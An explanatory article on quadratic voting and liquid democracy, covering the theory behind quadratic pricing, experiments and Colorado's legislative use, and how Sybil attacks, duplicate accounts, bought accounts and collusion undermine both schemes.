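# Quadratic Voting and Liquid Democracy, and Their Reliance on One Identity per Person

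## One person, one vote, and what happens when accounts are not people

Quadratic voting and liquid democracy are proposals for changing how groups vote. Most elections and referendums follow the rule of one person, one vote, which gives every eligible person one equal vote on each question. Quadratic voting lets people put more votes behind the questions they care about most, while liquid democracy lets them hand their vote to somebody they trust. Online, votes are cast through accounts (registrations, logins or entries on a blockchain), and both proposals work as their designers intend only if each account belongs to one person who controls it.

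The proposals answer different complaints about one person, one vote. The first is that a ballot records which side voters are on but not how much they care. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, give the example of a town deciding whether to build a park. Ten thousand residents would each gain $100 from it, and 11,000 would each lose $2. The park loses the vote, although building it would leave the town $978,000 better off in total. The Spartans voted by shouting, which was a crude solution because a fervent minority could make more noise than a lukewarm majority. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, put the complaint in economic terms, arguing that the rule stops people from making a trade they would welcome, giving up influence on some issues to gain it on others. The park example assumes that a dollar means the same to every resident. Where it doesn't, adding up dollars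 favours the wishes of the rich.

The second complaint is that direct democracy demands too much attention. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, points out in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) that it expects every voter to weigh in on every question. Switzerland comes closer to this than most countries, with about four rounds of voting a year, but even there a popular initiative needs 100,000 signatures in a country of about eight million, which keeps the ballot short enough to read. Ford estimates that the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the population. If so, a country twice the size has twice as many voters, each facing twice as many questions, which makes four times the total work. Electing representatives reduces the work, but it gives a few hundred politicians more subjects than any of them can master.

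Quadratic voting is an answer to the first complaint. Each voter gets a budget of points, known as voice credits and usually equal for all, to spread over many questions. Casting v votes on one question costs v² credits, so each extra vote costs more than the last. A voter can express strong preferences on a few matters but then has far fewer credits for the others. In the park vote, the families who want the park would spend freely, and the mildly opposed majority would save their credits for other questions. Posner and Weyl's 2015 version used real money and redistributed the proceeds among the voters. Lalley and Weyl's version uses credits, which removes most of the worry that rich voters would have more influence.

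In a liquid democracy, a voter may vote directly or delegate their vote to another person, who may pass it on in turn, and the voter can take it back. Someone who follows schools but not health insurance could vote on schools and leave insurance to a nurse they trust. The term has no standard definition. Ford traces its first recorded appearance to a user called "sayke" on a now-defunct wiki. The novelist Robert Heinlein and the economist Gordon Tullock, among others, had suggested voting through freely chosen individuals long before.

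Both schemes allocate influence by account. In a quadratic vote, a person with two accounts has two budgets. In a liquid democracy, a person can create fifty fake accounts and have them all delegate to one real person, who then appears to be widely trusted.

### Why fakes get in

The standard name for this trick, a Sybil attack, comes from research on computer networks. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) defines it as one party forging multiple identities. Brian Zill, a colleague of Douceur's at Microsoft, suggested the term. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a work on blockchain communities, traces it to *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a person with dissociative identity disorder.

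Douceur had file storage in mind. A peer-to-peer system, where ordinary computers serve each other without a central server, might keep copies of a file on five machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it. If the five are one machine using five names, that machine can destroy every copy. A computer on the network therefore needs a way to tell whether two computers it doesn't know are separate machines.

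The paper's model is deliberately favorable to the defender. Every message from an honest machine reaches all the others within a fixed time, and nobody can jam the network. Nobody has enough computing power to break encryption, so an established identity can't be stolen. Machines know each other only through messages, because a direct cable would itself be a form of identification. If a defense fails under these conditions, that is stronger evidence against it than a failure in a hostile setting.

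In Douceur's model, a machine can learn about unfamiliar identities from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from identities it has already accepted. Douceur removes the agency and examines how well the other two sources work.

When a machine tests identities itself, two of them can show that they are distinct only by doing something together that a single machine could not, such as each solving a hard puzzle within the same minute. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass as ρ machines (rounded down). For example, if an old laptop must be able to join, a server a hundred times as powerful can join a hundred times. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, free its processor, and solve the next under a new name, without limit.

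Vouching by existing members does no better. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, then q attackers, or a smaller group with enough computing power to pose as q, can vouch for as many invented members as they like. Even a single weak attacker can get several identities accepted if the honest members run their tests at different times, because it can present one identity to the first q members, another to the next q, and so on. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of ten vouchers, the attacker can get 100 identities accepted.

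Even a few identities per machine can weaken a system. If a system can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile, and each hostile machine can pose as five, it can tolerate only a fifteenth of its machines being hostile.

Without an authority, then, a system is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, if everyone tests every identity at the same moment, and if the number of vouchers a newcomer needs exceeds the number of bad actors in the whole system. Douceur calls these conditions "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable" at large scale, and concludes from this that fake identities can in practice always get in. The lemmas are proved, but this last step is a judgement about real computer networks. Some designers of voting systems have tried to get around it by using the fact that people, unlike computers, have one body each. A crowd that gathers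 in one place at one time meets the demands for equal resources and simultaneous testing rather well. Somebody still has to count the crowd, though, and a town that accepts another town's count is relying on vouching again.

Douceur also warns that many systems implicitly rely on an authority. A network that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on whoever allots the addresses. A website that asks for a phone number depends on the phone companies, and getting past its check costs about as much as a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that, over the year to July 2025, sellers charged an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan to get a fake account past the usual text-message check. At the American price, a thousand fake voters would cost $260. The purchased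 numbers don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts this way, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

### Wallets and DAOs

Many of the groups that have tried these voting rules keep their records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain with no central keeper. There an attacker does not even need a phone number. An account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, is a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's software picks the private key at random and computes the public one from it. No authority is involved, and creating such an account costs nothing, according to the project's documentation, *Ethereum accounts*. Strictly, a wallet is the application a person uses to access an account, but writers on voting usually say "wallet" for the account itself.

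A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a body that governs funds or software by votes recorded on a blockchain. *Farewell to Westphalia* gives the example of a condominium board that records its meetings, decisions and spending approvals this way. Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, in which each unit of the group's own cryptocurrency carries one vote. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev et al., 2020) calls the result "one-dollar-one-vote" and describes most such governance as rule by the wealthy. One advantage of token-weighted voting is that owners gain no votes by posing as many people, since 1,000 tokens carry 1,000 votes whether they are in one wallet or a thousand.

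That protection disappears when a DAO tries to count people, because a rich holder can open thousands of wallets and put one token in each. Opening the wallets is free, but using them is not quite free. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a study of voting in five large DAOs, counts the network fees for distributing the tokens and casting each vote, plus any set-up charge or minimum balance the DAO imposes. These costs apply to each wallet, and only a high cost per wallet would deter somebody with a great deal at stake.

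### Four conditions

Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) breaks "one person, one identity" into four conditions. The paper proposes gatherings at which each attendee receives one anonymous voting token. Each attendee must control their own token, nobody may get two, organisers must not invent attendees, and practically anyone who wishes to take part must be able to. A vote that meets only three of these conditions can still go wrong.

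Suppose a tenants' association with 100 members votes online on whether to pave over a garden, and an honest count would be 60 against and 40 for.

1. Every account is a real person. Here this fails: a supporter of the paving registers 21 invented tenants, and the motion passes by 61 to 60.
2. Nobody has two accounts. All the tenants are real, but 21 supporters sign up a second time with their work email addresses. The motion again passes by 61 to 60.
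3. Every eligible person can get an account. The association, stung, now demands a passport scan. The invented tenants and the second accounts vanish, and so do 21 opponents who have no passport. The motion passes by 40 to 39.
4. The person controls the account. Everyone has exactly one account, but a supporter pays 11 opponents for their passwords and votes in their place. The motion passes by 51 to 49.

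In a simple majority vote, blocking an opponent from voting shifts the margin by one vote, the same as adding a fake supporter. Taking over an opponent's account shifts it by two, because it removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. An attacker will therefore pay up to twice as much for an opponent's account as for a fake one.

The third condition tends to be harder to meet when organisers enforce the first two more strictly. Siddarth and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that 1.1 billion people have problems with official identity documents. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high price of fake accounts in Japan and Australia partly to photo-ID rules for SIM cards, but such rules are also an obstacle for people without papers. Strict enforcement can also reduce privacy. Vitalik Buterin has argued that even cryptographically shielded digital IDs carry risks that come "specifically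 from attempting to uphold a one-identity-per-person property", according to Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* (2025).

### Fakes, duplicates, bought accounts and coalitions

People who write about cheating in online votes often call every kind "Sybils", which hides differences that determine whether a remedy can work. A fake account, like those of the invented tenants, has no real person behind it, while a duplicate belongs to someone who already votes through another account. A flawless identity check would keep out both.

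Checking that each account belongs to a different real person would not stop someone from buying control of an account. The owner is real, has no other account and may have proved this in person, but somebody else now decides how the account votes. Controlling many such accounts, usually by paying their owners, is known as puppeteering. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) documents it on Idena, a blockchain that required its members to prove every few weeks that they were human and unique. The checks kept bots out, but puppeteers still came to control a large share of the accounts. The paper therefore distinguishes two kinds of resistance to Sybil attacks, filtering humans from bots and filtering out humans who act like bots.

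A coalition consists of real people, each controlling one account, who agree on how to vote. Under one person, one vote, this is ordinary politics. Forty tenants who agree cast forty votes, just as they would have if they had never met. But under a rule that makes forty votes cheaper for forty people than for one person, an agreement to trade support benefits everyone in it. Coordinating to get around a rule that assumes people act separately is called collusion, and identity checks cannot prevent it because nobody has lied about who they are.

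It can be hard to tell a coalition from a set of bought accounts. A tenant who takes $20 to click "yes" has sold a vote but kept the account; if the buyer also keeps the password, the tenant has lost the account too. Some of the pools of accounts on Idena were cooperative, and Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that the problem of humans acting like bots could not be coherently separated from collusion. Detection software has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since it detects only that accounts behave alike. A married couple who share an internet connection and most of their opinions can look very much like one person with two accounts. An account flagged as probably fake or duplicate may therefore belong to an honest voter.

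## How quadratic voting works, and how it fared with registered voters

Suppose for now that every account belongs to a different person who controls it, and that each voter has 100 voice credits to spend on votes for or against a list of proposals. Casting v votes on a proposal costs v² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5, and ten votes on one proposal use up the whole budget. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ballot with four votes for one proposal, three against another and one for a third, which costs 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. A proposal passes if the votes for it outnumber the votes against. Spent credits are gone, and the organisers decide whether unspent ones expire or carry over to a later ballot.

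A voter who spreads credits across questions gets more votes in total than one who concentrates them. A hundred credits buy ten votes on one question, or five votes on each of four questions, for a total of twenty.

Suppose the tenants' association with 100 members now has ten questions on the ballot, one of them whether to repair the lift. The 30 tenants on the upper floors badly need the repair, while the other 70 would mildly prefer to keep the money. In an ordinary vote, the repair loses by 70 to 30. In a quadratic vote, if each upper-floor tenant spends 36 credits on the repair, which buys six votes, and each of the others spends 4 against it, which buys two, the repair wins by 180 votes to 140. The upper-floor tenants then have 64 credits each left for the other nine questions, while their neighbours have 96. If the 70 had cared enough to spend 9 credits each, they would have cast 210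 votes and kept the money.

### Why the price is the square of the votes

Many pricing rules would make each extra vote dearer than the last. Lalley and Weyl choose the square because of how a self-interested voter would respond to it. Say that a voter gains u if her side wins and loses u if it doesn't, measured in credits, so that turning a defeat into a victory is worth 2u to her. Say also that she thinks each extra vote has a chance p of doing that. Then v votes bring her an expected gain of 2puv. If c(v) is the price of v votes, she chooses v to make

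2puv − c(v)

as large as possible. She should keep buying until the next vote costs as much as she expects it to bring, which in symbols is c′(v) = 2pu. When the price is v², its slope is 2v, and the condition becomes v = pu. Her votes are proportional to how much she cares. If everyone has the same p, all the votes on a question add up to p times the sum of everyone's u (with opponents counted as negative), and the side with more at stake in total wins. On this reasoning, the upper-floor tenants cast three times as many votes as their neighbours because they cared three times as much.

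No other exponent has this property. Let the price be v raised to some power a greater than 1. The same condition then gives

v = (2pu/a)^(1/(a−1)),

so votes grow with u raised to the power 1/(a−1), which equals 1 only when a is 2. The table shows how the lift vote would go at different exponents if the upper-floor tenants care three times as much as the others. The last column counts the votes of each lower-floor tenant as one.

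| Exponent a | Votes of an upper-floor tenant, relative to a lower-floor one | Result for and against the lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 59,049 | 1,771,470 to 70 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 270 to 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 90 to 70 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 52 to 70 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 33 to 70 |

With a cubic price, the lift loses, although its supporters have more at stake (90 against 70). If the price rises too slowly, a few voters with strong preferences can outvote a group with more at stake overall. With an exponent of 1.5, one tenant who cares ten times as much as each of 50 opponents casts 100 times as many votes as each of them and defeats all 50, although their combined stake is five times as large. As the exponent approaches 1, the voter who cares most decides the result. As it grows towards infinity, the rule approaches one person, one vote.

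Lalley and Weyl turn this into a theorem. They call a pricing rule robustly optimal if the votes people choose favour the side with the larger total value for every p, every number of voters N and every possible set of values. Among smooth, convex prices that treat votes for and against alike, a rule is robustly optimal if and only if it is quadratic, meaning that the price is a fixed multiple of the square of the number of votes. A cubic price would still pick the side with the larger total value in many ballots, since the theorem shows only that it must fail in some.

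The theorem also rests on assumptions that a real vote might not meet. All voters have to agree on p. Credits have to keep a steady value for later use, which requires many questions, none of them overwhelming. The society has to regard the way it handed out the credits as fair, because the theorem treats a credit's worth of satisfaction as equally important whoever feels it. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of voters, numbered from 1 to N. Someone who is on the list twice can buy the same votes for fewer credits, so votes no longer reflect how much people care.

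### What happens when voters think about each other

The assumption that everyone has the same p is the hardest to defend, because the chance that a vote matters depends on what all the other voters do. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, work out what happens when voters take this into account. In their model, N people face one yes-or-no question and buy votes with money. Each knows their own value and the distribution everyone's values are drawn from, but not the other people's values. In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by buying a different number of votes, p differs between voters, but it is nearly the same for almost all of them, so their votes are nearly proportional to their values.

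If opinion is evenly balanced on average, people buy votes roughly in proportion to how strongly they value the outcome, and that proportion shrinks with the fourth root of N. With sixteen times as many voters, each buys half as many votes. If values lean towards yes, the yes side will almost certainly win, and its total settles near a fixed number of votes however large the electorate grows. With a much lower total, many opponents would find it worth paying to overturn the result, and with a much higher one, people would stop buying because nobody's vote would matter. Because the total stays near that number, a very fervent opponent can buy enough votes to win alone when the result flips sharply at a near tie. Lalley and Weyl call such voters extremists and show that the chance of having one in the electorate is of the order of 1/N.

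Lalley and Weyl measure lost welfare as expected inefficiency, which shrinks to zero as N grows in both lopsided and balanced electorates. Elsewhere they give the usual rate as 1/N, so ten times as many voters means about a tenth of the loss. That rate fits the rarity of extremists in lopsided electorates, but for balanced ones it is a conjecture. They also report numerical work by Weyl and a co-author, which found that in small groups quadratic voting rarely loses more than a few percentage points of the best possible welfare, while one person, one vote can lose nearly all of it.

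### Money, credits and token balances

Writers use "quadratic voting" for three different arrangements, and the equilibrium result belongs to only one of them.

The result was proved for voters who pay real money. The organisers then refund each voter the average of what the others paid, which leaves each voter's incentives unchanged. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with three voters who pay 46, 141 and 51. The first gets back 96, the average of 141 and 51, and gains 50. The second gets back 48.5 and loses 92.5. The third gains 42.5, and the organisers keep nothing.

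The obvious objection to this version is that wealth is unequal. If a dollar matters a tenth as much to a rich voter as to a poor one, then by the same reasoning as before, the rich voter will buy ten times as many votes for the same strength of feeling. Those votes cost a hundred times as much, because the cost is the square of the number bought, but the rich voter will still buy them. Lalley and Weyl concede that using real money may be unjust where wealth is as unequal as it is in most societies. Posner and Weyl, in *Quadratic voting and the public good*, also question whether a rule should aim to maximise total income, and recommend an artificial currency to defuse the most important criticisms.

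An equal budget of voice credits lets voters show which questions matter most to them, but not how much they care compared with other voters, a drawback that advocates mention less often. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, derive how a voter should divide a fixed budget if each extra vote matters equally on every question. The votes on each question should be proportional to the voter's value for it, divided by the square root of the sum of the voter's squared values, which measures how much the voter cares overall. A tenant with 100 credits who values two questions at 3 and 4 should cast six votes on the first and eight on the second. A neighbour who cares ten times as much about both, with values of 30 and 40, should cast the same ballot. The side with the larger total value still wins if people care about equally much overall, or if a society decides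 to count them as though they did.

The theory of this version is also newer. Casella and Sanchez noted that nobody had analysed equilibrium when voters divide credits among several elections. Georgescu and colleagues formally modelled one election with several options and a fixed budget, and proved that a computer can efficiently check whether a given set of ballots is an equilibrium. They argue that the welfare results for voting with money should also hold for credits in a large electorate, since each person spends less and less as the number of voters grows.

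The third arrangement gives each wallet votes equal to the square root of its token balance, so a wallet with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes and one with 100 tokens gets 10. Spending 100 credits also buys ten votes, but here the holder keeps the tokens and votes with the same weight on the next question. No voter has to give up influence on one question to gain it on another, so the derivation above does not apply, and the votes measure holdings rather than strength of feeling. The formula narrows the gap between large and small holders, provided large holders do not split their tokens among several wallets.

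### Do people vote as the theory expects?

Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that any of this mathematics would hold for real voters. They argue that equilibrium play is so complex and refined that social and psychological forces would most plausibly determine how people vote. Several groups of researchers have given people quadratic ballots to see what they do.

Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, tested the money version on 250 students from the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. The sessions took place in a laboratory, so nobody could open a second account. Groups of three or eleven chose between two options over many rounds. In each round the computer randomly assigned every student a preferred option, worth 10 points with a probability of three quarters and 70 points otherwise. Students gained that value if their option won and lost the same amount if it didn't. In a majority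 vote they picked one of the options. In the quadratic vote they bought between zero and ten votes and received a refund equal to the average of what the others had paid.

Majority voting and quadratic voting can produce different winners. For example, two students might each value A at 10 points while a third values B at 70. Majority voting picks A, for a net loss of 50 points to the group. Under quadratic voting, the theory predicts that the students who want A will buy one vote each and the one who wants B will buy five, so B wins and the group has a net gain of 50 points.

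After twenty rounds under both rules, each group chose by majority vote which one to use for the last twenty. Of the 20 groups of eleven, 18 chose quadratic voting, but only 4 of the 10 groups of three did. Goeree and Zhang then compared the points these groups earned with the most they could have earned, on a scale where tossing a coin would average zero. Quadratic voting reached 93% in groups of three and 85% or 89% in groups of eleven, depending on the price of votes. Majority voting without mistakes on the same values would have reached 79% in groups of three and 71% in groups of eleven. The whole advantage came from rounds in which the minority had more at stake in total than the majority. In those rounds, majority voting scores −100% by construction, while quadratic voting scored about 50%. When the majority had more at stake, quadratic voting scored above 90%, slightly worse than majority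 voting without mistakes.

The students did not follow the equilibrium closely. Those with little at stake bought too many votes, including when the price was halved, though the lower price should have made no difference to them. They seem to have thought more about the price of a vote than about its chance of mattering. A model in which voters overestimate their chance of changing the result fits their bids quite well. Kaplow and Kominers were therefore right that people would depart from the theory, but the departures did little harm in this experiment because students who cared more still bought clearly more votes.

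A second finding bears on the fear that zealots would buy results. Students with low values earned more under quadratic voting than they would have under majority voting, in groups of every size, because they received refunds from the heavy buyers. Students with high values gained in groups of three, broke even in groups of eleven when votes were cheap, and lost when votes were expensive. These results are little guide to how rich and poor voters would fare, because the experimenters handed out the points and no student had more money to spend on votes than the others.

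### Surveys of people with their own opinions

In laboratory experiments, researchers assign participants' values and so know the right answer. They don't know it for opinions people already hold, so they have usually compared quadratic ballots with ordinary surveys.

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, used a panel run by Toluna, a large market research company. A screening section admitted only people who were at least 18 and registered to vote in the United States. This was enough for an opinion survey with nothing to win, but the panel pays members in points for each survey they complete, which gives people a reason to join twice.

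The survey covered ten political issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. One group of 1,095 people answered on a Likert scale, from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". Another 1,048 watched a 90-second introduction and then voted quadratically with 100 credits. A third group of 1,055 did both. Completion rates were similar, at 65% for the quadratic survey and 68% for the Likert one. People using quadratic voting spent 132 seconds voting, compared with 102 on the Likert scale, and revised their answers on about a third of the issues, compared with 8%.

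When people feel strongly about everything, their answers to ordinary surveys don't show their priorities. In the group that used both methods, 13% gave the strongest possible answer on eight or more of the ten issues on the Likert scale. On the quadratic ballot, where votes used up a limited budget, only 7% of the same people cast three or more votes on that many issues. At the end, the researchers asked respondents which issues they would like more information about in order to take action. Among strong supporters of a proposal, the share who wanted information was the same under both methods, about 42%. But on the quadratic ballot, people who had cast four or more votes wanted it more often than those who had cast three, a difference the Likert scale can't show because it puts all of these people in one category.

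Respondents had more trouble with the remainder of their budget. Fewer of them than expected cast zero votes on an issue. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that people with a few credits left over spent them on single votes about matters on which they had meant to stay neutral. For example, nine votes on one issue use 81 credits and four on another use 16, leaving 3 credits, exactly enough for one vote on each of three other issues. A few hundred such votes could tip a close question that hardly anyone cares about. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest letting people cast fractions of votes or save credits for later. Respondents liked the quadratic survey slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5, and some complained that the budget kept them from saying how they truly felt. Two randomised experiments described in *I can show what I really like* made the same comparison on Amazon Mechanical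 Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers recommend quadratic voting for measuring relative preferences, provided respondents have enough credits.

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through the same website and asked them about four propositions being prepared for the state's November ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks by the police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. To weed out careless respondents, they added a fictitious fifth proposition whose text told readers to skip it. This would catch a crude bot or someone clicking at random, but not an attentive person with two accounts.

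Casella and Sanchez doubted that voters needed to see the squares. About half of the respondents got a simplified quadratic ballot with four choices: one vote on each proposition, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or a single vote worth 2. The squared weights in each choice add up to between 4 and 4.5. To give the vote some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed. Respondents also divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance, and the researchers used these scores as the benchmark.

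Forty per cent of these voters chose the single heavy vote, though the points they had given implied that only 24% should have. Fewer than one in ten voted on all four propositions. People apparently enjoyed casting the heavy vote more than the theory predicts, and the simplification did not eliminate this preference.

The quadratic ballot produced the same four winners as a majority vote. On immigration, the closest vote, the proposition failed by 136 to 130 in the majority count and by 124.6 to 124.4 in the quadratic one. Four results cannot show much about a voting rule, so Casella and Sanchez built 10,000 artificial electorates by drawing respondents at random from their sample, with repeats. Using the ballots those respondents had actually cast, a minority won at least one proposition in 35% of the electorates. On a scale from 0 for random decisions to 100 for always siding with the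 larger total of points, quadratic voting scored 98 and majority voting 95. The gap was not statistically significant, and majority voting had left little room for improvement.

Despite the average result, voters as a whole would have been better off under majority rule in 36% of the electorates where a minority won something. That figure would have been 14% if everyone had spread their votes as the theory advises. Casella and Sanchez found that also giving each person an ordinary vote on every proposition cut it from 36% to 17%. The ordinary votes pull the outcome back towards majority rule, which limits the damage when people put all their quadratic votes on one question.

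### Colorado's Democrats

All of these voters were taking part in research and had little at stake in the outcome. In the spring of 2019, the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting for a decision they cared about. They had $40 million to spend and more than 100 bills to choose from, which would together have cost over $120 million. The year before, each member had picked 15 bills, which produced "this big blob" of bills with similar support, as Representative Chris Hansen told The Colorado Sun (2019). A friend of Hansen's put him in touch with Weyl.

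According to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, each of the 41 caucus members received 100 tokens to spread over 107 bills. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin. Nobody put all 100 tokens on one bill, and many members cast single votes on a long list of bills, since a first vote took only one token. Hansen admitted that some colleagues had to remind themselves what a square was, but a computer program did most of the arithmetic.

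The organisers could easily establish who was eligible to vote, since the electorate was 41 elected politicians who knew one another by name. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes a similar poll in 2021, for which they sent each member a unique link. RadicalxChange is a foundation that Weyl helped to start, and it built the voting software. A link doesn't identify the person who clicks on it, but in a small caucus a member who found that someone else had used theirs could quickly report it.

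The tally was a guide for the party's leaders, who still decided which bills got money. Some bills near the bottom of the list, including an overhaul of the state's sales tax collection, survived because the leaders thought them too important to drop. Referendums on legalising sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds, two of the session's most significant proposals, also drew few votes. Hansen said members knew these would get money anyway and saved their tokens for bills in doubt. This is sensible, and the theory predicts it, because a vote on a foregone conclusion has almost no chance of changing the result. A low score therefore did not show that members cared little about a bill, since the tally measures value properly only if a vote has the same chance of mattering on every bill.

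Nobody can say whether the House chose better bills than it would have otherwise. Hansen thought many of them would have been funded under any procedure. Democrats in the state Senate ranked their favourite bills instead that year, partly because they feared glitches in new software. Senator Rachel Zenzinger found ranking more straightforward and the outcome similar. The comparison is loose, because the two chambers had different members and knew different bills well.

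The method still spread. In 2020 officials in the governor's administration used it to set priorities for working groups from several agencies, after a practice round on favourite Colorado sports teams. Senate Democrats adopted it in 2021 and Senate Republicans in 2022. In July 2023 a conservative nonprofit sued the leaders of both chambers because the members' votes were secret, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Colorado law forbids public bodies from taking formal action by secret ballot. In January 2024 a Denver judge, David Goldberg, ruled for the nonprofit. He called quadratic voting "a useful tool" but barred legislators from using it without full transparency, Roberts reported in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*. By April the Democrats had replaced it with another procedure, Goodland (2024) reported in *The votes are in and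 here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*. In *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, RadicalxChange draws a lesson about transparency in public bodies.

The ballots had been secret because Hansen wanted members to vote for what they really wanted, without pressure from colleagues and leaders. A public record of every ballot lets citizens see how their representatives used their credits, but it also lets anyone who has made a deal for those credits check that it was kept.

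## What splitting into several accounts does to quadratic voting

Now let one voter open several accounts. What she gains depends on where the credits for the new accounts come from.

Suppose first that she has a fixed stock of credits and can move them between accounts, as people can when their votes come from the tokens they own. Since v votes cost v² credits, an account with B credits can cast √B votes. If she divides the B credits evenly among n accounts, each account casts √(B/n) votes, and together they cast

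n × √(B/n) = √n × √B.

A voter who splits her credits evenly among several accounts multiplies her votes by the square root of the number of accounts. With 100 credits, one account casts 10 votes, four accounts with 25 credits each cast 20, and a hundred accounts with one credit each cast 100. She gains because each additional vote from the same account costs more than the last. The tenth vote from a single account costs 19 credits, which would buy the first vote from each of 19 new accounts. If the rules allow fractions of a vote, she can gain more by splitting further. Ten thousand accounts with a hundredth of a credit each cast a tenth of a vote each, for a total of 1,000 votes.

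Organisers who use voice credits usually give every account its own budget, so a person with n accounts can cast n times as many votes. In the tenants' quadratic vote on the lift, the repair won by 180 votes to 140. An opponent who registered five invented tenants and spent all 100 credits of each against the repair would add 50 votes and defeat it by 190 to 180. In the ordinary vote, where the repair lost by 70 to 30, its supporters would have needed 41 invented tenants to reverse the result. The quadratic vote takes fewer invented tenants to reverse partly because it was closer, and partly because real tenants kept most of their credits for the other nine questions, whereas an invented tenant's credits can all be spent on one.

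In the version with real money, a voter with extra accounts has to pay for the extra votes, but they are still worth buying. Lalley and Weyl (2017), in *An Online Appendix to “Quadratic Voting”*, show that if v votes cost kv², a voter with stake u in the outcome who treats her chance p of changing the result as fixed buys pu/k votes. Buying V votes through n accounts costs n × (V/n)² = V²/n, so k falls from 1 to 1/n and she buys n times as many votes. The table compares the three cases for a voter who would cast ten votes with one account.

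| Accounts | 100 credits divided among them | 100 new credits for each | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 votes | 10 votes | 10 votes for $100 |
| 4 | 20 votes | 40 votes | 40 votes for $400 |
| 100 | 100 votes | 1,000 votes | 1,000 votes for $10,000 |

The last column holds only while p stays the same, so it overstates what she would buy once her votes are a large share of the total.

Refunds give people a further reason to open accounts in the money version. The three voters who paid 46, 141 and 51 each got back the average of what the other two paid, so the first got back 96 and gained 50. If she adds a fourth account that buys no votes, her real account gets back 64 and the new one 79.33, and her gain rises to 97.33. The extra money comes from the other two voters, and the vote doesn't change.

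### Why one token, one vote is immune

The gain from splitting depends on how fast the price of votes rises. If v votes cost v^a, dividing a fixed budget among n accounts multiplies the votes by n^(1−1/a). With a hundred accounts, the budget buys about 1.5 times as many votes when a is 1.1, 10 times as many when a is 2, and about 22 times as many when a is 3. The gain disappears only when a is 1 and every vote costs the same.

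In token-weighted voting, a wallet with w tokens gets f(w) votes. Splitting or merging wallets leaves an owner's total votes unchanged only if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all amounts x and y, and the only increasing functions with this property are the proportional ones, f(w) = kw. A square-root rule gives owners more votes if they split their tokens among several wallets, while a rule that squares the balance gives them more votes if they pool their tokens in one. A DAO that looks only at balances therefore can't give its largest owners less than proportional voting power without also giving them a reason to split their tokens.

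Under token-weighted voting, large owners still have a reason to split their tokens across accounts, because doing so hides their control. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, describe an owner with 51% of the tokens who spreads them over many addresses. The DAO then looks decentralised, although one person decides every vote. They propose a measure that counts blocs of voters with the same interests instead of addresses, and prove that splitting leaves it unchanged. Because nobody can observe voters' interests directly, it is more useful for reasoning about decentralisation than for measuring it in practice.

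### How many fakes would it take?

*Concave is the New Linear* credits Lalley and Weyl with explicitly warning that high-stakes uses would be hazardous without central identity verification. In the manuscript of their 2018 paper, Lalley and Weyl instead advise against using quadratic voting for politics or corporate governance until people have experimented with it at smaller scales. They don't mention identity checks there, although their theorem assumes that no voter is listed twice.

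Weyl (2015) does examine fake identities in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, a working paper that a journal published in 2017, and he is not very worried about them. He considers one person who poses as L people in a vote with real money. His example is California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. He assumes that a few people care enormously about the outcome. In his main case, the number of people with a stake above a given level falls with the cube of that level, so doubling the level leaves one-eighth as many people above it. To be conservative, he assumes that the cheat is the person in the state who cares most about the outcome.

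If one side is clearly ahead and overturning the result would take T votes, those votes cost T² from one account but only T²/L from L accounts. The stake that makes buying them worthwhile is then L times smaller. Because the number of people with at least a given stake falls with the cube of that stake, L³ times as many people have a large enough one. Without fraud, the chance that an electorate of N voters contains anybody willing to buy the result shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Fraud therefore starts to matter when L³ reaches about √N, or when L is about the sixth root of N. For 37 million people, roughly the population of California, the sixth root is 18. Weyl's estimate is one to two dozen identities, and he gets the same figure for an evenly balanced electorate.

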